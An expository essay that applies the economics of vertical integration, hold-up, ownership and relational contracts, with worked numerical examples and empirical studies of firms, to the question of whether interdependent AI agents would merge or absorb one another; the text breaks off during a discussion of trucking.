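# Merger and absorption among mutually dependent AI agents

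## What it means for dependent agents to merge

Parties that depend on each other can keep trading as separate units or merge into one. Firms buy their suppliers, states federate, and some bacteria that once lived independently have become parts of other cells. AI agents that trade with one another may face the same choice, because they might also be able to combine, perhaps much more easily than firms or states can.

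The older expectation is that trade keeps the parties separate and at peace, since a trader that destroys its partner loses whatever the partner supplied. Montesquieu wrote the best-known version of this idea in 1748, in *About The Laws in The Relation that they have with Commerce*, the twentieth book of *The Spirit of the Laws*. He wrote that two nations that trade become dependent on each other, one with an interest in buying and the other in selling, and so commerce naturally inclines them to peace. Later writers called this *doux commerce* (gentle commerce), though Schumacher notes that Montesquieu did not use the term.

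There is decent evidence that trade reduces conflict between countries. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The “Peace Dividend” of International Trade*, studied pairs of countries from 1962 to 2014. Because friendly countries both trade more and fight less, the economists focused on trade growth caused by cheaper air transport rather than by politics. This growth was largest between countries with a roundabout sea route, such as Lithuania and Iraq, which are 14,000 kilometres apart by ship and under 3,000 by air. More trade made conflict both less likely and less intense. *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War* (CSIS, 2026), which one of the economists co-wrote, estimates that doubling trade reduces the number of conflicts by roughly 30 percent.

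The rival claim is that strong enough dependence ends in union. The trade data provide little evidence about this because they cover only pairs of separate countries, and two states that unite are no longer a pair. Uniting is also very hard for states, so a finding about them may not apply to parties that can unite easily.

The two claims are more closely related than they seem. Norman Angell, who wrote on the eve of the First World War, described two men in a leaky boat far from shore, one rowing and one bailing. The rower threatens to throw the bailer overboard, and the bailer answers that the rower would then drown too. Angell concluded that neither could use force on the other. But Baldwin (1980), in *Interdependence and power*, points out that Angell and like-minded writers thought dependence would make the world very unpleasant unless people adapted, for instance by disarming or by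 setting up a world government. So some of them already saw a kind of union as a way to adapt to dependence.

### Agents, copies and operators

*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) uses "AI agent" to mean a system that takes a general instruction, then forms and carries out a complex plan, which may involve buying, selling and bargaining. Its example is an instruction to make a million dollars on a retail platform from a stake of $100,000. Today's agents run on language models. A model's weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that training has set, and anyone who has the weights can run as many copies as their hardware allows. The operator is the person or firm that puts a copy to work and tells it what to do. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download and alter. Others keep the weights and sell access to the model, in which case the operator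 depends on the developer for the agent itself.

It is not always obvious who depends on whom. Suppose a retailer's agent deals every day with a shipper's agent. The retailer may need the shipper badly, but it could replace its own agent the same day. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues define AI agents as systems that act on behalf of human principals. Such an agent has no business of its own to merge, so its principal would decide. The claim that dependence drives *agents* together applies in full only to agents that hold resources and pursue goals over time. Hadfield and Koh discuss giving agents legal personality, with assets that a court could seize, but they treat this as one possible route and note that there isn't yet even a system for registering agents. They also warn that nobody can be sure what a trained agent is optimising.

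### How deep the dependence goes

Baldwin separates two meanings of dependence. In the weaker sense, A depends on B if events at B affect A, as when prices in two markets move together. In the stronger sense, A depends on B if ending the relation would greatly harm A. Only the stronger sense is relevant to merging. Baldwin draws on the economist Albert Hirschman's observation that a country's gain from trade and its dependence on trade are the same quantity, because the gain is exactly what the country would lose if trade stopped.

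The sociologist Richard Emerson made the idea more precise. According to Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, A's dependence on B rises with how much A cares about what B provides and falls with how easily A could get it elsewhere. B's power over A then equals A's dependence on B. Emerson left the exact function open. The simplest version subtracts A's outside option, meaning what A would get if it left, from what A gets by staying:

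dependence of A on B = (A's payoff with B) − (A's outside option)

Say agent A runs warehouses and agent B forecasts demand for them. A earns 100 with B and 20 without, so its dependence is 80. B earns 100 with A and could earn 90 from other customers, so its dependence is 10. B can therefore demand large concessions before A leaves, but A can demand only small ones from B. If B could also earn only 20 without A, each would depend on the other by 80 and neither would have the advantage. Emerson insisted that power would still exist in such a relation, because each side would have great control over the other. He thought one might even speak of the relation controlling them both.

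He also proposed averaging the two dependences to measure a relation's cohesion. For the question of merging, the smaller of the two is probably the better guide. The lopsided pair above averages 45, which looks substantial, yet B would lose little if A left. Deep interdependence means that *each* party would lose much if the other left and could not soon replace it.

One-sided dependence tends to lead to outcomes other than merger. Emerson thought it unstable, and his remedies for the weaker party included finding other sources and learning to want what the stronger party provides less. Among very unequal AI agents, even the weaker ones might not depend on the stronger. In the theoretical model of *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (2026), the more powerful agents bring no economic benefit to the weaker ones in any long-run equilibrium. If that held in practice, the weaker agents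 would lose nothing in trade when the stronger ones left, so the two could not merge out of mutual need.

How easily a partner can be replaced matters as much as the size of the gain. Baldwin remarks that a country that grows rich by trade comes to depend on trade, though not necessarily on any one partner. AI agents may have unusually many alternatives. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) discusses the possibility of "hyper-switching", in which agents continuously search for better options and move between them. The paper treats this as a danger to markets that would otherwise settle into cooperation. Hyper-switching would also keep agents from depending heavily on any one partner, and an agent that can find an equally good supplier in a second has little reason to merge with its present one.

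### From trade to absorption

Relations between two parties range from a single purchase to the disappearance of one of them. Where a relation falls on that scale depends on who controls the assets, whose goals direct the combined unit, and whether a party can leave. Control here means what economists call residual control, the right to make any decision about an asset that a contract leaves open.

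| Relation | Who controls the assets? | Whose goals direct the unit? | Can a party leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot trade | Each party controls its own | No joint unit exists | Yes, after any deal |
| Long-term contract | Each party, within agreed limits | Each party's own, within the contract | At the end of the term, or by paying for the breach |
| Alliance | Each party, apart from what they pool | Each party's own, plus a shared aim | Yes, at the loss of what it built for the alliance |
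| Merger | The new unit | A combination of both parties' goals | Only by dividing the unit |
| Absorption | The absorbing party | The absorbing party's | The absorbed party no longer decides |

A merger forms one unit in which the goals or claims of both former parties still count. In an absorption, one former party directs the unit and the other no longer directs itself. Real cases often don't fit neatly into either category.

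When two carmakers form a joint venture to build a battery plant and each owns half, the plant works like a merger. A joint board controls it, both owners' aims count, and an owner who wants to leave must sell its share or break up the plant. The carmakers remain rivals in everything else, so the scale has to be applied to each activity separately.

The same goes for federations. In 1950 European governments concluded that pooling coal and steel would make war between France and Germany "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible", according to the European Union's page on the Schuman Declaration, the proposal that began the process. Six countries put the two industries under a common authority but kept their own armies and taxes, so they had merged in coal and steel and were at most allies in other matters. Unions of states also differ in whether members can leave. Britain left the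 European Union by giving notice, but an American state has no right to do the same.

A cash takeover is the clearest absorption, since the buyer gains control and the sellers' claims end with the payment. When two companies swap shares, the owners of both keep a stake, so by the questions above that is a merger, even if one company's managers end up running the combined company. Accountants draw the line differently. The IFRS Foundation's *International Financial Reporting Standard 3 Business Combinations* sets rules for "the acquirer", and Grant Thornton's *Identifying the acquirer* explains that in every business combination companies must name the party that obtains control as the acquirer. Some companies objected that all the parties survive in a true merger. The standard's approach at least suggests that one party usually ends up in control, which is a reason to examine closely any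 union described as one of equals.

Two copies of one model run by different owners do not form a single unit, because each owner controls its own copy's resources, sets its task and can switch it off. Hadfield and Koh expect problems when firms use copies of the same agent, since the copies would tend to make the same mistakes at the same time, but this similarity in behaviour does not make them one unit. Copies that one operator directs towards one goal do form a single unit, even if there are a thousand of them.

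### The argument in five premises

The case for expecting dependent AI agents to unite can be set out as follows.

1. Deep interdependence creates hazards that ordinary contracts leave in place.
2. Integration removes those hazards more cheaply than better contracts do.
3. Merging costs AI agents far less than it costs firms, organisms or states.
4. Contracting does not become cheaper by as much.
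5. The parties can agree on terms, or one of them can impose terms.

If all five hold, the agents consolidate into fewer independent units, rather than coexisting and trading as one might have expected.

The hazards begin with relationship-specific investment, which is spending whose result is worth much more with one partner than with any other. Suppose the warehouse agent rebuilds all its systems around one forecaster's data. The forecaster can then demand a higher price, because the money is already spent and the new systems are worth little with any other forecaster. Economists call this hold-up. A contract helps only with the events its drafters foresaw, and Hadfield and Koh see the same gap in AI, where designers cannot write down everything they want from a system. Mutual dependence may itself reduce the hazard, however. Gulati and Sytch (2007) argue that firms that depend heavily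 on each other have a stake in keeping the relationship smooth, which leads to more trust, more joint action and better exchange of information. If they are right, some deeply dependent partners can do without a merger.

The claim that integration is the cheaper remedy for hold-up rests on a comparison of costs, as does Ronald Coase's theory that firms exist because using the market is costly. The claim can be false even where hold-up is severe, because a large unit has its own waste and internal conflicts.

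Merging could be easier for AI agents than for firms or organisms. A firm that buys another has to reconcile two staffs and their habits, and a bacterium takes a great many generations to become part of its host. Hadfield and Koh argue that much of what limits the size of firms comes from people, who communicate slowly and dislike work, whereas artificial agents could pass information almost instantly and have goals designed to prevent shirking. Wei Dai goes further in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), where he says it seems likely that future AIs could merge outright by combining their utility functions, the numerical rankings of outcomes that guide their choices.

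The premise about contracting is perhaps the most doubtful, because the abilities that would make merging easy would also make contracting easy. Shahidi and colleagues expect AI agents to dramatically reduce transaction costs, the costs of finding, negotiating and completing deals. Hadfield and Koh describe work in which programs that can read each other's source code cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player ordinarily does better by betraying the other. They also cite experiments in which learning agents cooperated better once they could write formal contracts with each other.

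Whether two parties merge depends on how the cost of merging compares with the cost of staying separate. Suppose that merging costs them 100, while staying separate under the best available contract costs them 40 in drafting, monitoring and remaining hold-up. They stay separate, and they still do if AI divides both costs by ten. They merge only if contracting becomes the more costly option, for example if its cost falls to 30 while the cost of merging falls to 10. An argument that AI agents will merge therefore has to show that they can merge easily and also explain why contracts between them would remain costly.

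The last premise covers both merger and absorption. Agents merge when they agree on terms, but an agent strong enough to dictate terms may absorb the other. Emerson's equation suggests that neither agent can dictate terms when they depend on each other equally. When dependence is unequal, the less dependent agent can, provided it wants to combine at all. The agents' operators may also object to a union that both agents want.

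Consolidation can also have causes other than dependence. If one AI developer outcompetes the rest and they close, the number of independent units falls even though none of them merged with a partner it needed. A more concentrated AI industry would therefore be weak evidence for the argument. Stronger evidence would be agents, or their operators, merging with partners they could not replace.

The argument also does not imply that consolidation would be peaceful. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines conflict as any outcome, among parties whose interests partly clash, in which some party could have done better without making another worse off (an outcome off the Pareto frontier). By that definition, two agents that merge willingly are still in conflict if they then waste half their resources quarrelling over the other half. An agent that surrenders to a threat before any damage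 occurs, however, may avoid conflict.

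## Why a firm buys its supplier or keeps contracting

A carmaker that needs car bodies can buy them from another company or buy the company itself. Economists call buying the company vertical integration, and they have argued for almost ninety years about when it pays. The first two premises of the argument about AI agents come from their work, so their theories can help determine whether needing a partner is a reason to buy it.

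### Coase's boundary

In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) asked why companies exist, with people following a manager's instructions, if prices steer resources to their best use. He answered that using prices brings transaction costs, which he called "marketing costs" (Essential Scholars, 2023). Hiring an employee avoids many of these costs because the employee agrees once to follow instructions within certain limits, so the employer does not have to negotiate each task.

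Coase then had to explain why one giant company does not do everything. He argued that as a firm grows, each extra transaction costs more to organise inside it. The firm therefore expands until organising one more transaction inside costs as much as carrying it out on the market.

Suppose that arranging any service on the market costs a firm 10, and that it could organise four services in-house for 4, 6, 8 and 11. The firm does the first three itself and buys the fourth. If better contracting then lowers the market cost to 7, the firm keeps only the first two in-house. Cheaper management would have the opposite effect, bringing more services in-house, which is why models of firms staffed by AI depend on both costs.

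Dependence plays no part in this account. Two firms could need each other badly and still contract cheaply. Coase's rule locates a firm's boundary once the costs are known, but it is little help in predicting which transactions will be costly.

### Assets that suit one partner

In the 1970s, Oliver Williamson supplied much of the missing explanation by pointing to relationship-specific investment. Many suppliers may compete for a buyer's business before a deal. Once one of them has built a plant to fit that buyer's product, competition largely ends because neither side can do as well with another partner. If something then happens that their contract doesn't cover, either side can hold up the other by demanding better terms. Williamson thought bringing the transaction inside one firm would reduce this danger.

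Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, use an example to show how much one side of a contract can take from the other. A printer installs a press for a publisher who agrees to pay $5,500 a day. The press has fixed costs of $4,000 a day and costs $1,500 a day to run, so the printer just breaks even. The next-best publisher in the area would pay $3,500. Once the press is in place, the first publisher can cut its offer to slightly more than $3,500, and the printer is still better off accepting, although it now loses almost $2,000 a day. Economists call the part of the printer's return that the publisher can seize, here $2,000 a day, an appropriable quasi-rent.

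The printer can do the same to the publisher. A newspaper cannot wait a week for another press, so the printer might falsely claim that its press has broken down and ask for more money. The publisher would find the lie hard to prove in court. Klein and colleagues use this to explain why newspaper publishers generally own their presses, while book publishers, who plan further ahead and can use a press anywhere in the country, generally do not.

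The danger of being cheated is costly even when nobody cheats, because firms that fear it hold larger stocks, keep standby equipment they would otherwise not want, and choose less specialised machines.

To explain integration, Klein and colleagues also assume that as assets become more specific, the cost of contracting rises faster than the cost of running a larger firm. They call this assumption crucial. Their reason is that the parties spend more on drafting and policing a contract when more is at stake, while the work of managing a machine depends little on how specialised it is. That sounds plausible for a printing press, but it could fail for other kinds of asset or owner.

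Their best-known case is General Motors and Fisher Body. In 1919 GM signed a ten-year contract to buy almost all its closed car bodies from Fisher, which needed expensive stamping machines to make them. Exclusivity protected Fisher, but on its own it would have let Fisher overcharge GM. The contract therefore set the price at cost plus 17.6 percent, barred Fisher from charging GM more than it charged other carmakers for similar bodies, and sent disputes to arbitration.

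Demand then moved sharply towards closed cars, which made up more than 65 percent of GM's output by 1924. GM thought Fisher's price was too high, since Fisher was now spreading its capital over far more car bodies. Fisher also refused to build its plants next to GM's assembly lines, which would have tied it even more closely to GM. GM had held 60 percent of Fisher's shares since 1919, but the Fisher brothers seem to have kept control of the company, including the right to decide where to build plants. GM completed the merger in 1926.

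Economists have argued over how well the record supports this account. If it is right, the two companies depended on each other from the beginning, and a contract was enough for some years, until demand changed and the contract's pricing formula no longer worked well.

### A tool worth building that nobody builds

In a simple example of hold-up, a supplier can build a tool for 70. The tool would be worth 100 to one buyer, who has no other source, and 20 to anybody else. Building it would create a gain of 100 − 70 = 30, but the two cannot agree on a binding price beforehand.

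Once the supplier has built the tool, the 70 is gone whatever happens next, so it gives the supplier no bargaining power. If talks fail, the supplier can sell the tool elsewhere for 20 and the buyer gets nothing. Agreement is therefore worth 80 more to the pair than failure. If they bargain as equals, each receives what it would get if talks failed plus half of that 80:

supplier's receipts = 20 + (100 − 20)/2 = 60

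This is 10 less than the tool cost. A supplier that expects this will not build the tool, and the gain of 30 is lost. The buyer loses too, since it would have gained 40. It would promise to pay 75, but the promise is useless if the buyer can renegotiate the price afterwards.

The supplier and the buyer depend on each other equally. The supplier gets 60 with the buyer and 20 without, so by the measure of dependence taken from Emerson, it depends on the buyer by 40. The buyer gets 40 with the supplier and nothing without, so it also depends by 40. Equal dependence stops either side from dictating terms, but it doesn't help get the tool built, because the supplier pays the whole cost before the bargain and shares the gain afterward.

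The supplier's payment depends on how specific the tool is to the buyer. If the tool were worth *x* to other users, the supplier would receive (100 + *x*)/2, which covers the cost of 70 only when *x* is at least 40. The supplier may therefore prefer a more general tool. Suppose such a tool also costs 70 and is worth 90 to the buyer and 60 to other users. The supplier would receive 75 and build it, but the total gain would be 20 instead of the 30 possible with the more specific tool.

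An adequate contract would solve the problem without a change of ownership. The buyer and supplier could agree on a price of 80, leaving the supplier 10 better off and the buyer 20. This requires a court that can tell whether the supplier delivered the tool it promised. Or the buyer could pay half the cost of the tool, leaving the supplier 25 better off and the buyer 5. The buyer must then be able to check that its money went into the tool, because otherwise the supplier would do best to keep the money and build nothing.

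In Grossman and Hart's model (*The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, 1986), it makes no difference whether the parties integrate if they can contract in advance on either their investments or how they will later use their assets, because they can then obtain the full gain under any pattern of ownership. AI agents that could verify each other's spending, or write contracts covering many more events, would therefore lose this reason for merging, however specialised their investments were.

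### What the absorbed party loses

If a buyer and its supplier can't write an adequate contract, it isn't obvious why the buyer taking over the supplier should help. The supplier's former owner becomes an employee, and is presumably just as self-interested as before. Oliver Hart remarks in *An Economist's Perspective on the Theory of the Firm* that Williamson never explained how integration makes people less opportunistic, or what its drawbacks are.

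Grossman and Hart argue that if integration could only reduce costs, firms would never have a reason to stop growing. A buyer could acquire its supplier, keep the old owner on as manager, pay the new subsidiary the old contract price and give the manager all the subsidiary's profit. Nobody would be worse off, and the buyer could step in whenever the old arrangement worked badly. Coase had explained the limit by how much one owner can manage, but Grossman and Hart answer that an owner can always hire another manager.

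Their own explanation starts from residual control. In their example, a publisher contracts with a printer for a certain number of copies of a book, and a second print run that the contract does not mention turns out to be profitable. Whoever owns the press decides whether the second run happens. A printer who owns the press can demand a share of the profit, while a publisher who owns it can order the copies. On this view, integration depends on who owns the assets and has little to do with job titles. An independent insurance agent and an employed one may earn the same commission, but the independent agent owns the client list.

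In the formal model, two managers first make investments that no contract can describe. Later they learn what the situation requires, bargain freely and always settle on the best use of the assets, splitting the gain from agreement equally. No waste occurs at that stage. The waste comes earlier, because each manager invests with the later bargain in mind:

manager's return on investment = ½ (return if the two agree) + ½ (return if talks fail)

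In the model, the two managers always agree, so only the return under agreement matters to the pair, and it ought to count in full in their decisions. But the possibility that talks could fail still distorts those decisions. Ownership changes what each manager could fall back on. A manager who acquires the other firm's assets would be in a better position if talks failed, and so usually has more reason to invest, while the manager who gives up those assets usually has less.

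Grossman and Hart conclude from this that separate ownership is close to ideal when each firm's results depend mainly on how its own assets are used. In that case, a takeover in either direction can do great harm. If one firm's results hardly depend on how either set of assets is used, the other firm should own both.

In the tool example, suppose the tool has to be built into the supplier's workshop, so the buyer cannot own one without the other. If the buyer acquires the workshop and pays the 70, it can use the tool without anyone's permission, and the gain of 30 is no longer lost.

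But the supplier had also been using the workshop to develop a process for other customers. This work took effort worth 60 and brought in 100, for a net gain of 40. As a manager, the supplier now needs the new owner's permission to use the workshop, and the new owner needs its know-how. If they split the 100 equally, the manager gets 50, which is less than the 60 of effort, so it stops the work. Absorption therefore saves 30 but loses the net gain of 40 from the other customers.

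Absorption does more harm than good in this example when the effort costs between 50 and 70. If the effort cost 45, the manager would still make it, because 50 would cover the cost, and absorption would do no harm. If it cost 75, the manager would stop, but the loss would be only 25, less than the 30 saved.

A court could not enforce the new owner's promise to leave the manager alone, because residual control consists of the decisions that no contract has settled. In *Incomplete Contracts*, Hart describes the same difficulty in the Fisher Body merger. If Fisher's managers cut their costs after the merger, GM could respond by lowering the price it credited to them for each body, so they might see little point in looking for savings.

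If the tool can be separated from the workshop, a cheaper remedy is for the buyer to own the tool, hire somebody to run it and leave the supplier independent. The pair would then gain the 30 from the tool and keep the 40 from the other work. The theory is about who should own each asset, and often the answer is to transfer one asset and keep the two parties separate.

Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, extended the theory to larger groups and defined ownership more narrowly, as the right to keep others from using an asset. Their example is a luxury yacht with a chef, a skipper and a rich customer. The chef can spend 100 to learn a cuisine worth 240 to the customer but useless anywhere else. Other skippers are easy to find.

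If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef must later bargain with both the skipper and the customer. A three-way split gives the chef 80, so the chef does not learn the cuisine. If the customer owns the yacht, the chef bargains only with the customer, and a two-way split gives the chef 120, so the chef learns it. The chef would also learn it if the chef owned the yacht. Giving control to someone whose agreement would otherwise be unnecessary creates an extra chance of hold-up.

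Hart and Moore conclude that assets that are useless without each other, such as a yacht's hull and its galley, should have one owner, and that unconnected assets should have different owners. They also find that someone who is indispensable to an asset should own it, even if that person has no investment to make.

Their result most relevant to dependence concerns the extreme case in which every party is indispensable to every asset. Ownership then makes no difference. A group missing even one party can produce nothing extra with the assets, so owning them improves nobody's bargaining position. Integration therefore achieves nothing, even though mutual dependence is about as deep as it can be.

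A firm can buy a machine it depends on, but after buying a company it still depends on the people whose skills it needs, and they can refuse to work. AI agents might be different, because a trained model's skill lies in its weights, which can be transferred like a machine. Hart and Moore assume that skill stays with the person who learned it, so their result applies only to AI agents whose skills a buyer could not take or copy.

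The property-rights theory has a known weakness with large companies. Hart and Holmstrom (2002), in *Theory of Firm Scope*, observe that when two large companies merge, their chief executives often own little of either company before or after, so the change in ownership should not affect their incentives as the theory describes. Holmstrom (1999), in *The Firm As A Subeconomy*, objects that the model, taken literally, explains why individuals own assets but not why firms do. The theory fits owner-run businesses much better, and an AI agent that held and managed its own resources would probably be closer to one of those than to a listed company.

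### Promises that enforce themselves

Most business partners deal with each other repeatedly, rather than once as assumed so far. Klein and colleagues cite evidence that firms rarely go to court to enforce their agreements. Firms rely instead on the threat of lost future business to deter partners from cheating.

Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2001), in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm*, turned this into a model. A relational contract is an informal agreement that lasts because both sides value the future relationship more than what they could gain by breaking it. It can cover things that both partners can see but could never prove to a court, such as whether a piece of work was really good. If one side cheats, the other never trusts it again, and the two fall back on ordinary dealing. The agreement can hold when

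total temptation to cheat ≤ (1/*r*) × (joint value per period of cooperating − joint value per period of the best fallback)

Here *r* is the interest rate per period, and 1/*r* is today's value of receiving one unit every period, starting next period. Suppose that cheating would gain 60 once and that cooperation is worth 10 a period more than the fallback. The condition becomes 60 ≤ 10/*r*, so *r* can be at most 1/6. Economists often state this condition using the discount factor, 1/(1 + *r*), which is today's value of one unit received next period. Cooperation holds when the discount factor is at least 6/7, or about 0.86. Less patient partners would cheat, as would partners who doubted that the relationship would last.

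Partners can trust each other to cooperate if their discount factor is at least *T*/(*T* + *V*), where *T* is the temptation to cheat and *V* is the value of cooperation per period. Deeper dependence raises *V*, which lowers this threshold. If *T* is 60 and *V* rises from 10 to 20, the required discount factor falls from 6/7 to 3/4. Some partners who could not have trusted each other before now can, and they have less reason to merge because they would lose more by cheating.

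Deeper dependence can also raise the temptation, because there is more to gain from exploiting a partner who cannot leave. If *T* doubles to 120 as *V* doubles to 20, the requirement goes back to 6/7. Klein and colleagues argue that the more one partner can seize, the more expensive it becomes to keep that partner honest through the promise of future business. Dependence makes a partnership steadier only if the value of the future relationship grows proportionally more than the gain from a single betrayal. Gulati and Sytch's claim that mutual dependence builds trust seems to require that this is usually the case.

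Some businesses create dependence on purpose. Klein and colleagues describe the ice-cream chain Tastee-Freeze, which made its franchisees buy all the equipment for soft ice cream except one patented part, the feeder. It rented them the feeder for a dollar a month. A franchisee that lost its franchise for poor quality also lost the feeder, and the rest of its equipment was then worth much less. This gave franchisees a strong reason to keep their standards up. It also exposed them to unfair cancellation, though cancelling franchises unfairly would have made it harder for the chain to sell new ones.

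Good alternatives make cooperation harder to sustain. If the partners could get 6 of the 10 by dealing with others, cooperation would add only 4 a period and the required discount factor would rise to about 0.94. Baker and colleagues show that even a mediocre market can prevent a better informal arrangement inside a firm, because a party that cheats can fall back on the market. AI agents that could switch partners in a second would be hard to exploit through hold-up, but the same ease of switching would leave them little to lose by breaking a promise, unless other agents heard about it.

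Promises of this kind can also break down when both sides know which deal will be the last, because each expects the other to cheat on it. No future business then deters cheating on the deal before it, and so on back to the first. Klein and colleagues suggest several remedies. A third party can hold a deposit. A company can build a reputation that it could later sell, so that it has something to lose even on its final deal with a particular customer. People may also prefer to trade within a group, such as a church or a country club, whose other members will punish a cheat.

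A buyer and supplier still need trust after they integrate. In the tool example, suppose the supplier makes a new tool every period because the buyer has promised to pay 80 for it. If the buyer breaks its promise to an independent supplier, it still has to bargain for the tool and pay 60, so it saves only 20. If the maker is an employee, the buyer already owns the tool and can pay nothing, which saves 80. Keeping the promise is worth 30 a period to the pair, since without it nobody would make the tool. The promise is therefore easier to keep between separate firms, where the required discount factor is 20/50, or 0.4, than inside one firm, where it is 80/110, or about 0.73.

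Baker and colleagues prove that, in their model, a firm that takes over a transaction cannot reproduce the market's incentives. This partly supports Williamson's claim that no firm can copy the market where it works and step in only where it does not.

In other circumstances integration makes promises easier to keep. An independent supplier owns what it makes, so it may put effort into raising the product's value to outsiders just to improve its bargaining position. If the price outsiders would pay varies widely, a supplier will want to break a fixed agreement when the price is high, and a buyer will want to break it when the price is low. An employee has no product to sell elsewhere, which is why Baker and colleagues find that widely varying supply prices favour integration.

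### When dependence favours integration

Taken together, the theories predict integration only when partners have to make investments specific to the relationship, face an uncertain future and cannot write complete contracts. Without specific investment, a partner who is offered worse terms can leave. Without uncertainty, the two can settle everything at the start. If contracts could cover whatever might happen, it would not matter who owned the assets. Even when all three conditions hold, integration is a mistake if the effort lost from the absorbed party is worth more than preventing hold-up. It may also be unnecessary if the partners are patient and expect to deal with each other for a long time.

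Dependence alone is not one of the listed reasons to merge. Suppose the warehouse agent and the forecasting agent would each lose 80 if the other left. If the forecasts come in a standard form and anyone can check their accuracy the next day, a long contract that pays for accuracy would protect both agents. They could depend on each other for years without any reason to merge. They would have a reason if each had rebuilt its systems around the other's and their needs kept changing in ways neither could predict.

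Baker and colleagues give a further reason for separating dependence from the need to integrate. Dependence is how much more an asset is worth inside the relationship than outside it, whereas an investor's incentive is how much a little more effort would add to what the investor receives. Suppose that the tool already exists and that extra work costing 10 would make it worth 16 more, both to the buyer and to everyone else. The supplier's price would rise from 60 to (116 + 36)/2 = 76, so the supplier would do the work. If the same work raised the tool's value only to the buyer, the price would rise to (116 + 20)/2 = 68, and the supplier would not do it. The buyer and supplier depend on each other heavily in both cases, but worthwhile work goes undone only in the second.

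Hold-up may also matter less in practice than the theory suggests. In discussions with Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, people who arrange alliances emphasised spillovers (the effects of one firm's activities on another's business) more than specific investment and hold-up (*Relational Contracts in Strategic Alliances*, 2002). Two companies may therefore combine because each keeps affecting the other's profits, even if neither has built anything that only the other can use.

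The argument implies that how much two firms trade is a poorer guide to whether they will merge than how much of what each has built would lose its value if the other left, how often unforeseen events make their contracts inadequate, and whose effort would suffer under a new owner.

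## How often dependent firms and states unite

Economists have mostly tested the theories of integration by looking at which parts a manufacturer makes and which it buys. On the whole, manufacturers make the specialised parts themselves, as we would expect if Williamson and Klein were right about specific investment.

### Parts, mines and plants

Monteverde and Teece (1982), in *Supplier Switching Costs and Vertical Integration in the Automobile Industry*, compared 133 components used by General Motors and Ford. They rated each component by the engineering effort behind it, because a supplier that helps develop a part gains know-how that the carmaker cannot easily find elsewhere. The carmakers were more likely to make a part themselves if it had taken more engineering. Masten (1984), in *The Organization of Production*, examined almost 1,900 components of an aerospace system. He estimated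 that the contractor would itself make about nine in ten of the components that were both complex and specific to the system, and almost none of those that were neither.

Lafontaine and Slade (2007), in *Vertical Integration and Firm Boundaries*, reviewed some twenty-five years of this research. Across many industries and several measures of specificity, firms were more likely to integrate when investments were more specific and when products were more complex. The review also reports that chains with both company-owned and independently run outlets tend to own fewer of them where sales depend heavily on the local operator's effort. This fits the view that people work less hard for a new owner than for themselves. Grossman and Hart's model has had few direct tests because it depends on what each side would earn if talks failed, which researchers can rarely observe.

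These studies support the direction of the first two premises, but they are weaker evidence of how often dependent firms and states unite. For example, a firm might be five times as likely to make a specialised part as a standard one and still buy most of its specialised parts from other firms.

Coal-fired power plants better show what very dependent partners do. Some plants stand beside a mine, so the mine has one practical customer and the plant has one practical supplier. Joskow (1987), in *Contract Duration and Relationship-Specific Investments*, studied 277 contracts between coal suppliers and American utilities in force in 1979. He measured how closely investments were tied to a particular trading partner by whether the plant stood at the mine, how much coal the contract covered and which region the coal came from. Buyers in the East could choose among many small mines, while buyers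 in the West relied on a few large ones and often had boilers designed for a particular coal.

Joskow found that partners with more specific investments signed longer contracts. Contracts for plants at the mine ran more than a decade longer than otherwise similar ones, and western contracts ran roughly a decade longer than eastern ones. Utilities bought most of their coal under contract. Some owned their mines, and Joskow had found earlier that this was more common where the plant stood at the mine. Partners with specific investments faced the hazard in the first premise, and many of them dealt with it by signing longer contracts.

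Joskow later found that prices under these long contracts followed the cost of mining more closely than they followed the market price, so when coal became cheaper in the 1980s, many utilities went on paying more than new buyers did. A utility that owned its mine would have had a similar problem, since it would have been mining coal it could have bought for less.

A firm can also own establishments that hardly trade with each other. *Vertical Integration and Input Flows* (Atalay, Hortaçsu and Syverson, 2014) used US Census Bureau records of shipments from plants whose owners also had establishments further down the same production chain. It counted shipments as internal if they went to a postal area where the firm owned a suitable establishment, which probably overstates internal trade. Even so, roughly half of the upstream plants reported no internal shipments. *Intrafirm Trade and Vertical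 Fragmentation in U.S. Multinational Corporations* (Ramondo, Rappoport and Ruhl, 2016) similarly found that the median foreign affiliate of American multinationals shipped nothing to the rest of its company.

Atalay and his co-authors suggest that firms own production chains largely to share intangible inputs such as management skill. If firms bought suppliers mainly to secure supplies, one would expect those supplies to go to the new owner. Atalay's team found that after a change of owner, a plant came to resemble the acquiring firm's other plants in several ways. If their explanation is right, a firm's useful knowledge would predict what it buys better than its need for a supplier's goods would.

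Ownership does make physical trade easier, however, even if many firms still find outsiders good enough. In *How Wide Is the Firm Border?* (2019), the same three economists and Li estimated that owning an additional establishment in a postal area increased shipments there by the same amount as cutting the distance by 40 percent.

### What changes when a firm owns its partner

U.S. airlines provide a test of the second premise, that integration is a cheaper remedy than better contracts, because results under the two arrangements can be compared. Large airlines use regional airlines to fly many of their shorter routes, and they own some of these partners and have contracts with the others. When storms disrupt the schedule, the large airline may want to cancel or delay regional flights to protect its own, and no contract can list every such case.

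Forbes and Lederman (2009), in *Adaptation and Vertical Integration in the Airline Industry*, found that large airlines were more likely to use regional partners they owned on routes with worse weather or closer ties to the rest of their network. In *Does Vertical Integration Affect Firm Performance?* (2010), they compared airlines at the same airport on the same day. Airlines that owned their regional partner there had fewer delays and cancellations on their own flights, and the advantage grew in bad weather. This is some of the best evidence for the second premise. Yet large airlines kept many of their contracts with independent regional airlines, partly because independents pay their staff less, and owning one puts pressure on the large airline to close the pay gap.

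Trucking is closer to the question about AI, because a technology changed how well firms could monitor and direct one another. In the late 1980s and 1990s, American trucking companies began installing on-board computers. Simple ones recorded how a driver had driven. More advanced ones also let a dispatcher locate the truck and send it new instructions. Baker and Hubbard (2003), in *Make Versus Buy in Trucking*, examined whether companies with goods to ship then used their own trucks or hired a carrier.

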